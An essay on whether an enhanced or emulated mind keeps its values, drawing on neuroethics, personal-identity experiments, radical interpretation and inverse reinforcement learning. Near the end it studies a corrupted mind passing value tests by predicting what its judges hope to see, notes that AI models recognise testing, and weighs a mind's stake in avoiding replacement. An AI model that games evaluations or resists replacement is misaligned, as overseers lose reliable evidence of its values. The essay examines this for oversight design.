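The doctors judged him competent when he was not receiving stimulation, so they asked him to decide then. He chose the stimulation, and they had him legally committed to a psychiatric ward, as he wished.

This is advance approval in practice, because the doctors let the man decide about his future state at a time when they trusted his judgment. He was better placed to decide than the original Mira because he had already lived in both states, although he may not have remembered the mania accurately. His choice also shows that approval can reveal little about whether someone's values will be preserved. He may have thought the mania would damage much of what he cared about and accepted it because he wanted to walk.

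His debts don't show whether his values changed either. A man with an inflated opinion of himself may spend wildly because he expects every purchase to pay off, while still wanting to be solvent. In decision theory terms, mania could have distorted his probabilities without changing his utility function, or it could have made him stop caring about money.

Leentjens, Horstkötter and De Wert (2017) returned to the case in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*. They wrote that stimulation does not turn a patient into literally another person. Like divorce or bereavement, however, it can change his narrative identity, which includes his values, social roles and understanding of himself. They therefore think doctors should ask whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. Someone with anorexia, for example, might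 welcome the loss of a preoccupation that had taken over her life.

That advice relies on the patient's own approval, which stimulation may affect. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) contrast stimulation with drugs in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*. A pill wears off, so a patient often decides whether to take the next one when the effects of the last are weak. Stimulation usually continues until somebody turns it down, so the patient judges it while under its influence. Doctors can also ask him with the stimulation turned down, but the two answers may conflict, and then the doctors have to decide which to follow.

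### How often stimulation changes people

Philosophers may have written more about such cases than the evidence justifies. Frederic Gilbert and two colleagues argued in 2018 that the literature had inflated a "bubble". Pugh and colleagues report that, by Gilbert's team's count, only 12.5 per cent of first-hand studies gave significant evidence linking stimulation to changes in personality, identity, autonomy, authenticity, agency or self. This figure does not measure how many patients changed. None of the eight studies that had investigated the link included a control group, so the changes might come from relief of the disease. For example, a woman's marriage may become strained when she no longer needs her husband's care, or relief of a man's tremor may reveal a psychiatric problem he already had.

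Pugh and colleagues agree that the changes seem relatively rare, but they doubt that the trials Gilbert wanted could separate the two explanations. If a patient's personality changed whenever the current was on, even though his symptoms did not improve, the current would be the likely cause. In many reported cases, however, the personality change arrives with the relief and disappears when the current stops, which fits either explanation. Researchers would need a comparison group whose symptoms had improved as much by other means. Such patients are hard to find, because doctors typically offer stimulation only when other treatments have failed.

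Pugh and colleagues also think that the cause matters little, because a troubling change is troubling whatever caused it. That is reasonable in a clinic, but the cause matters more to anyone who judges whether values were preserved by how the change came about. Suppose a man leaves his dull job after the operation. He has acted on an old value if he had always wanted to leave and can now manage it, but he may have lost one if the current made him restless.

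Researchers who work with brain stimulation also give different estimates of how common personality changes are. In interviews by Zuk (2020), one called them rare, another said they occurred in "at least half the cases" of obsessive-compulsive disorder, and another thought they could be fairly common in Parkinson's disease, depending on where the electrodes go. These are impressions, and they may not conflict, because they concern different diseases and different parts of the brain.

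It is also hard to know what the patients were like originally. Mednet's *DBS bij patiënten met Parkinson en gedragsproblemen* reports results from EARLYSTIM, a randomized trial that compared stimulation plus medical treatment with medical treatment alone in Parkinson's patients. Stimulation reduced the behavioural side effects of the patients' medication. The drugs had already changed how patients behaved, so a change after surgery could bring a patient closer to who he was before taking them.

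### Psychedelics and belief

For *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (2021), Christopher Timmermann and colleagues surveyed people online before and after they used psychedelic drugs. Afterwards, participants were less inclined to think that reality is entirely physical and more inclined towards panpsychism, the view that mind exists throughout nature. These shifts lasted at least six months, but a shift towards fatalism did not last as long. Data from a separate controlled clinical trial supported the overall result.

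The people in the survey had chosen to take the drugs and may have expected to see the world differently. Those who were more impressionable beforehand tended to change more. Feeling emotionally close to others during the experience also seemed to contribute, so some of the effect may have come from the people they were with. A later study by Sandeep Nayak and colleagues, *Naturalistic psilocybin use increases mind perception but not atheist-believer status*, only partly supports the survey's findings. Its participants became more willing to attribute minds to things such as plants, but their metaphysical beliefs barely changed.

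The important finding for Mira is the readiness to see minds elsewhere. Suppose she moved her donations because evidence raised her estimate of the chance that insects can suffer. If a drug had raised the estimate by the same amount, she would have moved them in the same way, with the same utility function, and could have defended the move just as sincerely. She would meet the refined version of the first criterion in both cases. In the drug case, she would meet the third only if the drug had helped her notice a reason, rather than only making her feel convinced.

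### Whom observers call the same person

The Association for Psychological Science's *Who Are You?* retells the story of Phineas Gage, a railway worker in Vermont. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through his head. He had been hard-working and amiable, but afterward he became irreverent and profane, and his friends said he was "no longer Gage".

Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked in 2014 which changes produce this reaction. In one experiment, participants read about Jim, an accountant who receives replacement brain tissue after a car crash. In one version he thinks and acts as before, in another he has lost his memories, and in another he has lost his conscience and other people's suffering no longer moves him. Participants were least willing to call him "still Jim" when he had lost his conscience. Losing his memories also made them less willing, but by a smaller amount.

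*Neurodegeneration and identity* (2015) surveyed 248 people with a relative who had Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Relatives were most likely to feel that the patient had become a stranger in frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, and least likely in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Moral decline predicted the feeling best, and memory loss had no measurable effect of its own.

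These relatives knew the patients well, which makes their reports more convincing than answers about an imaginary accountant. But each relative reported both how the patient's behaviour had changed and how much the patient seemed like a different person, and someone hurt by a husband's coldness might exaggerate both. Dementia also almost always changes people for the worse, so we can't tell from the families' answers whether they were reacting to the size of the moral change or to its direction.

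Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, tested whether the direction of a moral change affects whether people think someone is still the same person. Half of 140 participants read about a kind Phineas who became cruel, and the other half read about a cruel Phineas who became kind. They rated the change from 1 (strongly agree that he is the same person) to 7 (strongly agree that he is a different person). The average was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind. Another 140 people read either about Parfit's young Russian, who fears losing his socialist ideals, or about a reversed version in which he starts out opposing them. The average was 3.63 for the man who abandoned his plan to give away his land and 2.85 for the man who decided to give it away after all.

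The differences are modest, and all four averages fall on the "same person" side of the scale. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues repeated the first experiment in *One—But Not the Same* and found nearly the same gap among 268 people. They also asked how many people the story described, not counting the doctors and two characters who debate the case. Over 90 per cent answered "one", whichever way Phineas had changed. So when participants said that cruel Phineas was a different person, most probably meant that he had become a different sort of man. This makes the experiments more relevant to Mira, because her colleagues know who she is but wonder whether she still cares about the same things.

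Tobia found a similar pattern in Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes Charlie, a man with an intellectual disability, exceptionally intelligent before his intelligence declines. One critic thought the intelligent Charlie was the real one, previously hidden by his disability. Another described the decline as a kind of death, even though it leaves Charlie much as he was at the start. Readers who think this way treat greater intelligence as an improvement. Tobia notes that the intelligent Charlie is also crueller and more selfish, so someone who cared more about kindness might say that Charlie disappeared after the surgery and returned at the end.

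### Approval mistaken for continuity

George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe offered an explanation in 2014. They described people whose behaviour had changed and asked participants whether the new behaviour came from the person's "true self", the deepest part of him, or from a "surface self" learned from others. Participants were more likely to attribute the behaviour to the true self when the change was morally good. If people believe that everyone is good deep down, they would think a cruel man becomes more himself when he turns kind, and that a kind man loses himself when he turns cruel.

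A further experiment tested observers who disagree about what is good. Liberals tended to see the true self in changes towards liberal views, and conservatives in changes towards conservative ones. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both experiments with 803 Americans after registering their plans. The effect of moral improvement held up but fell by about half, from 0.39 to 0.20 on a scale where 1 would mean that it explained all the relevant variation. The political effect rose much higher, from 0.04 to 0.35, though Lee and Feldman had changed the rating scale and let people call themselves independents. Participants also gave the true self slightly more credit for changes they thought fitted social norms. All the participants were judging strangers in short stories, and no one has shown that people judging a longtime colleague would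 be equally biased.

The bias may also affect judgments about what someone values. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) use the idea of a true self to explain why, when a man feels pulled in two directions, people are more likely to say that he values the side they think is good. The same bias could influence Mira's colleagues when they first write down what the original cares about, before her enhancement.

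*Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, a later paper by Tobia, reports that the direction of a change also affects judgments about ethical questions in neuroscience. In The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* on that paper, Jennifer Rowe suggests that people might be more willing to call Gage the same man if he knowingly embraced his new character. If she is right, a corrupted Mira who defended herself warmly would gain an undeserved advantage.

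A moral realist could use the fifth criterion to argue that observers are right to treat improvement differently. But liberals and conservatives give opposite verdicts on the same change, so they can't all be detecting moral truth. The criterion also requires that the original person was trying to value what is good, and an observer who assumes that everyone is good underneath will take that aim for granted.

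The title of the British study of bright children uses the approving word "enlightened", but a traditionalist could read the same figures as evidence that clever children grow up to hold worse values. Mira's colleagues who already worried about insects will probably find it natural to say that her donations express what she cared about all along. Those who prize loyalty will be quicker to say that the woman who broke her promises is no longer Mira. Both groups may be judging her partly by their own values while believing that they are only comparing her with her former self.

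## Whether any criterion can be checked from outside

Mira's colleagues would like a test whose result doesn't depend on what they approve of. Such a test requires a fact about whether she kept her values, observable evidence that bears on that fact, and the ability to interpret the evidence. Each of these can fail separately. There may be no fact to find, just as a complete record of a friendship may not settle whether it ended in March or May because there may be no exact date. The fact may exist but be unobservable, like which side of a coin on the seabed faces up. Or the colleagues may be unable to interpret the evidence, as when a patient sees only grey smudges in an X-ray that shows a radiologist a fracture.

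### Whether there is a fact to find

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and how his body would move in other circumstances. The interpreter must work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis was asking how the physical facts make it true that Karl has one set of desires and not another, rather than proposing a practical method. He assumed that two physically identical Karls could not want different things. If he was right, complete physical records of the original and the enhanced Mira would fully determine what each of them wants.

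Some questions about Karl might still have no answer. Lewis accepted this for cases where no interpretation fits a person perfectly and several compromises fit about equally well, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he did not believe that two conflicting sets of beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that the known rules of interpretation allowed this, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the rules. He called this his credo and gave no argument for it.

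The philosopher Donald Davidson seemed willing to accept more indeterminacy. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* reports that critics doubt whether the differences his theory allows are so harmless. The comparison understates the problem in Mira's case, because both scales give the same answer about whether today is hotter than yesterday, while two interpretations of the original Mira might differ on whether she ever valued promises for their own sake.

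*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* gives another reason to doubt that there is always a fact of the matter. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we treat things as having beliefs and wants because this helps us predict them. We also ascribe preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them, so an account of Mira's preferences could predict everything she does and still be a poor guide to what would satisfy her.

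Some questions about values can still be answered. If the original would have gone to prison before betraying a friend, and the enhanced mind would betray him for £50, she has not kept her loyalty on any reasonable interpretation. But before her colleagues design a test, they should find out which of the original's values were settled. She had no view about two Toms, for example, so testing whether she kept it would be worthless.

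### What choices leave open

Even where there is a fact, Mira's choices may not reveal it. Both Lewis and Davidson relied on a version of decision theory by Richard Jeffrey, in which an agent's preferences fix only the products of its probabilities and utilities. Suppose one mind thinks a project to help insects has a 40 per cent chance of success. On a scale where learning nothing new is worth 0, it values news of success at 6 and news of failure at −4. Another mind thinks success 60 per cent likely and values the same news at 4 and −6. The products match, since

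0.4 × 6 = 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and 0.6 × (−4) = 0.4 × (−6) = −2.4.

Two minds will have exactly the same preferences if their probabilities and utilities all differ in the same systematic way. An enhancement could turn one mind into the other, changing its utility function without any visible sign.

Decision theorists can remove this ambiguity, but *Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that each method requires more than an interpreter could work out from physical facts alone. Leonard Savage's theory requires preferences about impossible acts, such as one that has the same consequence whether a meteorite kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. James Joyce adds facts about which claims the agent finds more likely, but the interpreter can't determine those from behaviour. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditional statements. Someone might prefer learning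 that white wine will be served if there is chicken to learning that beer will be served if there is beef, but no choice between actual meals would reveal that preference.

Mira's colleagues have an advantage over this interpreter. They already know a lot about people and can ask Mira how likely she thinks success is, but they then have to trust her answer.

AI researchers face the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. They represent these goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. One reason is that the behaviour provides fewer independent numbers than there are rewards to find. For example, if someone faces ten situations with three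 options in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The frequencies with which she picks the options provide only 20 independent numbers, because the three frequencies in each situation must add up to 1.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how researchers close this gap with extra assumptions. They may assume that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities and that they know what one option in each situation is worth to her. Or they may assume the goal and infer the beliefs. For example, a player who is serving presumably wants to win the game. It is fairly plausible that a radically enhanced mind would have accurate beliefs, but this doesn't help the people judging it much if they don't know the real probabilities themselves.

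People's attitudes to time make the inference harder. Many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but would choose the £110 if both payments were a month later. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied agents who discount the future in ways that include this pattern. They found that inverse reinforcement learning generally can't infer enough about such an agent's rewards to identify its best course of action.

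### Goals, opposite goals and no goals

All these methods assume some fixed connection between what an agent wants and what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They described an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into conduct. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π, meaning what the agent does in every situation, and has to find a pair for which

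p(R) = π.

Suppose the enhanced Mira breaks a promise exactly when keeping it would do harm. This conduct fits a rational agent who wants to prevent harm. It also fits a perfectly anti-rational agent who wants to cause harm but always picks the option that is worst by her own standard, and an agent who wants nothing and follows a fixed habit. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function can fit the observed conduct, because some planner would turn it into that conduct. They assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would not help.

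When theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Describing Mira as a creature of habit adds very little to a description of her conduct, only that she wants nothing. A sensible description also has to specify her biases. In one experiment on bias, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would include many such details, so the simplest description is probably not the sensible one.

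This part of the argument is a conjecture. The shortest program that reproduces a person's conduct might work by calculating what she wants and then applying her biases. If so, the sensible description of her wants and biases would be only slightly longer than that program. But the opposite description would be only slightly longer still, because it just reverses the sign of the reward function and makes the planner pursue the reverse of whatever goal it receives. A strict preference for simplicity might still count slightly against those extra steps, but how much depends on the programming language, which is a poor basis for deciding whether Mira is kind.

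Armstrong and Mindermann also modelled a case close to enhancement, in which a machine can leave a person alone or override her. If it overrides her, she then pursues a goal it has chosen. Her conduct fits at least three descriptions. In the first, she always had a complicated goal, which called for one kind of action if the machine left her alone and another if it overrode her, and she pursued it rationally throughout. In the second, her goal never changed and the machine now makes her act against it. In the third, the machine destroyed her rationality, but by luck she still does what her complicated goal requires. The enhanced Mira's claim that she now sees what she cared about all along resembles the first description, and her colleagues' fears are closer to the second. Observing more of Mira's conduct could not show which of the two is correct.

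### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Nobody seriously thinks that Mira wants to do harm and is perfectly bad at it. Armstrong and Mindermann agree and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions can't come from observation alone, but combined with observation they can support firm conclusions.

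Lewis proposed two rules for choosing between interpretations of a person, whom he calls Karl. His Rationalization Principle requires the interpreter to ascribe beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does, which rules out the anti-rational interpretation of Mira. His Principle of Charity requires the interpreter to represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, by the interpreter's own standards but with allowance for Karl's different experience. Both rules are reasonable for ordinary strangers, but Charity is riskier for an enhanced mind, because a judge who assumes that Mira wants what she ought to want has nearly assumed that the enhancement did not corrupt her. Charity also allows observers' bias towards changes they approve of to influence the verdict.

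In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis regretted stating his problem as if Karl were a unique being. Since Karl is human, facts about other humans can help show what his mental states are. The enhanced Mira might be the only one of her kind apart from her own copies, so her judges would have less evidence.

Outside judges may be able to tell whether a person's values have changed without knowing exactly what they are, as long as the person's planner, the process that turns values into actions, stays the same. If the judges interpret the mind by the same rules before and after enhancement, a mistake about the original may be repeated and cancel out. But cognitive enhancement is meant to change the planner. Suppose a man always eats too much at parties and stops after his enhancement. If overeating was a failure of self-control, the enhancement helped him act on his values.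 If he valued the pleasure more than his health, he may have lost something. Which verdict the judges reach depends on what they assumed about him beforehand.

Different judges also make different assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Before the enhancement, Mira's colleagues should therefore write down their assumptions and ask her whether she accepts them. She may be wrong about herself, but this stops anyone from later choosing assumptions to fit a preferred verdict.

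### A test that the mind can see coming

Suppose the colleagues have agreed on their assumptions and designed a test of conduct. They are 90 per cent confident beforehand that the enhancement preserved Mira's values. A mind that kept its values passes 99 per cent of the time. A mind that lost them but knows what its judges hope to see passes 80 per cent of the time. If she passes, the probability that she kept her values is

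(0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.891 / 0.971 ≈ 0.92.

The test has hardly changed their confidence. Out of 1,000 such minds, 971 would pass, and 80 of those would have lost their values.

If minds that have lost their values pass only 10 per cent of the time, the result is very different:

0.891 / (0.891 + 0.10 × 0.10) = 0.891 / 0.901 ≈ 0.99.

Only ten of the 901 minds that passed would then have lost their values. Raising the pass rate for minds that kept their values from 99 to 100 per cent would make almost no difference, so the colleagues should focus on making the test hard to fake.

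Failing the test lowers their confidence from 90 per cent to about 31 per cent if the test is easy to fake, and to about 9 per cent if it is hard to fake.

Repeating the easily faked test may not help, because a mind that has worked out what its judges want will probably pass every time. Ten passes would then give the judges little more evidence than one, whereas ten independent passes would raise their confidence to nearly 99 per cent. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that AI models sometimes recognize when someone is testing them.

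The 80 and 10 per cent are invented, and Mira's colleagues would have no easy way to replace them with measurements. They would need a group of enhanced minds that they already knew had lost their values. Engineers could try to create one by altering copies of Mira, then see how often those copies passed. This would wrong the copies, if they are people. It would also measure only how well the test detects the kinds of damage the engineers thought of.

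### What a weaker judge can still use

Mira's colleagues are in much the same position as a juror who hears two scientists disagree. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to decide which of two experts to trust without becoming one: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence, signs of interest or bias, and their past records.

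He thought that past records might be the best of these. A novice can sometimes tell whether an expert was right before, because some claims become easier to check with time. In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether one happens.

Mira's colleagues could check her reasons by testing her predictions. Suppose she wants to break a promise to deliver a computer because she predicts that keeping it will leave a clinic without one it urgently needs. If she breaks the promise, nobody will see what would have happened had she kept it. So for low-stakes promises, they could toss a coin to decide whether she must keep her word, then compare the results with her predictions. If the predicted harms usually follow when she keeps these promises, she is at least right about the facts. If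 they rarely follow, and breaking her word usually benefits her, her reasons look like excuses. But a corrupted mind could predict harm just as accurately, so a good record would show that she is competent without showing what her motives are.

The enhanced Mira's arguments deserve less weight, because she would probably win debates with her colleagues whether or not she had kept her values. Goldman suggests that a novice who can't follow a debate may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. He treats this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise, and warns that a quick, smooth reply may show only polish. A second enhanced copy, instructed to argue the other side, would give her colleagues a more equal contest to judge, though both copies might share a fault.

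Agreement among copies is weak evidence for a similar reason. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. A follower's agreement adds no evidence if the follower would have agreed just as readily when the guru was wrong. A second opinion adds evidence for a claim only if, given the first opinion, it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If a hundred identical copies of Mira get the same question in the same circumstances and all report that their values are intact, their colleagues learn almost nothing from the other ninety-nine reports after hearing the first.

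Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and argues that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. There may well be exceptions, such as a follower who chose his guru carefully and so gives others some reason to trust the guru. But an identical copy did not choose whom to agree with, so this exception would not make the hundred reports more convincing.

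Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which reports funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time and those funded by drug companies 5 per cent. The enhanced Mira has a strong interest in passing if failure means her colleagues will replace her with an earlier version. She would have that interest whether or not she was corrupt, so it makes her testimony less useful without showing that it is false. Her colleagues could weaken the interest by guaranteeing that she will continue to exist if she fails, though without gaining more power.

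Weaker judges also aren't novices about everything. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes assessing a disputed issue directly from assessing the people who testify about it, and direct assessment is unpromising where experts know far more. Mira's colleagues, like the original, can still judge directly how she treats people who rely on her word, and reserve the indirect methods for reasoning they can't follow.

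### Evidence for each criterion

The table shows how these problems affect each criterion. It lists the two versions of the first criterion separately because they are open to opposite errors.

| Criterion | What would count as evidence | What stays unobservable | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dispositions | Choices and signs of feeling in matched situations before and after | Feelings behind the signs, and choices in situations nobody can stage | False fail, because learning also changes choices |
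| Same utility function | Choices when both minds have the same information, and stated probabilities | How far a choice comes from belief and how far from desire | False pass, because a mind can blame any change on new beliefs |
| Reflective endorsement | What each mind says after learning how the change happened | Whether the approval is sincere, and whether the change produced it | False pass if the enhanced mind decides; false fail if the original must approve in advance |
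| Legitimate route | Engineers' records, the timing of arguments, and copies that received only one of the changes | Whether an argument moved the mind or only accompanied the change | False fail, because a good change may have a history that nobody can follow |
| Idealized extrapolation | Agreement among copies that heard the same arguments in different orders | What the idealized original would really conclude | False pass, because judges may have to take the enhanced mind's word for it |
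| Moral truth | Signs that the original aimed to do right, and reasons for the new beliefs that others can assess | Whether the new beliefs are true | False pass for changes the judges like, and false fail for those they dislike |

The entries in the last column are judgments about typical cases, and better evidence could change them. A log of every step in Mira's reasoning would reduce false fails under the legitimate-route criterion, if someone could read it. Checking her after each small enhancement would make each comparison easier for the judges, but small undetected losses could still add up.

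Conduct is the easiest thing in the table to observe, but this doesn't make sameness of conduct the right criterion.

### What access to an emulation's workings adds

Mira's colleagues can look inside her, which gives them evidence that her conduct can't. Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to illustrate how the same action can fit opposite goals. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win the money and think the odds favor her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will.

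If Alice is a computer program, her code could show why she made her choice. Two possible programs make the same choice in this hand, but for opposite reasons. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

Reading the code works only if the parts labelled "cards" and "chance of winning" represent those things, and brains don't have labels. Engineers could try to work out what a pattern of activity in the original Mira represents by observing when it occurs and what changing it does. But enhancement might alter the patterns, and some of the altered ones might represent concepts that no human judge has. Steven Byrnes, in a question to Armstrong, guessed that even a perfect model of a brain would not help without a rule for turning a snapshot of the brain into beliefs,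 preferences and biases. Any such rule would contain normative assumptions.

Access to Mira's workings would be very useful even with an incomplete rule. Goldman describes a listener with his eyes closed who trusts a man's account of passing cars, until he opens his eyes and sees that the man is blindfolded. The engineers might similarly find that the processes behind Mira's explanations have no access to the processes that make her break promises. Her colleagues could then discount her explanations without following any of her arguments.

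Engineers could also make tests harder to fake by running a copy of the mind that has no memory of earlier tests and giving it experiences that closely resemble ordinary life. This might lower the share of corrupted minds that pass from 80 per cent towards 10, though a sufficiently capable mind might still notice that its world was artificial.

But even a perfect record that everyone read the same way would not show which criterion to use. Suppose it shows that the original Mira gave each kept promise a value of 80 units, and that the enhanced Mira gives promises no value in themselves. She changed after hearing an honest argument that nobody had chosen in order to influence her. The original would have accepted the argument if she heard it early, and rejected it if she heard a rival argument first. The enhanced Mira knows all this and approves of the change.

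She fails if keeping her values requires a fixed utility function, but passes if it requires only her present approval. When the criterion is a legitimate route, she passes if the argument exposed an error that her original self could have recognized. Under idealized extrapolation, she passes if one permitted order of arguments is enough, but fails if every order has to lead to the same result. No one can tell from the record whether promises really have moral weight. Her colleagues could agree about every event in her brain and still disagree about whether she kept her values, because they could have different views of what that requires.
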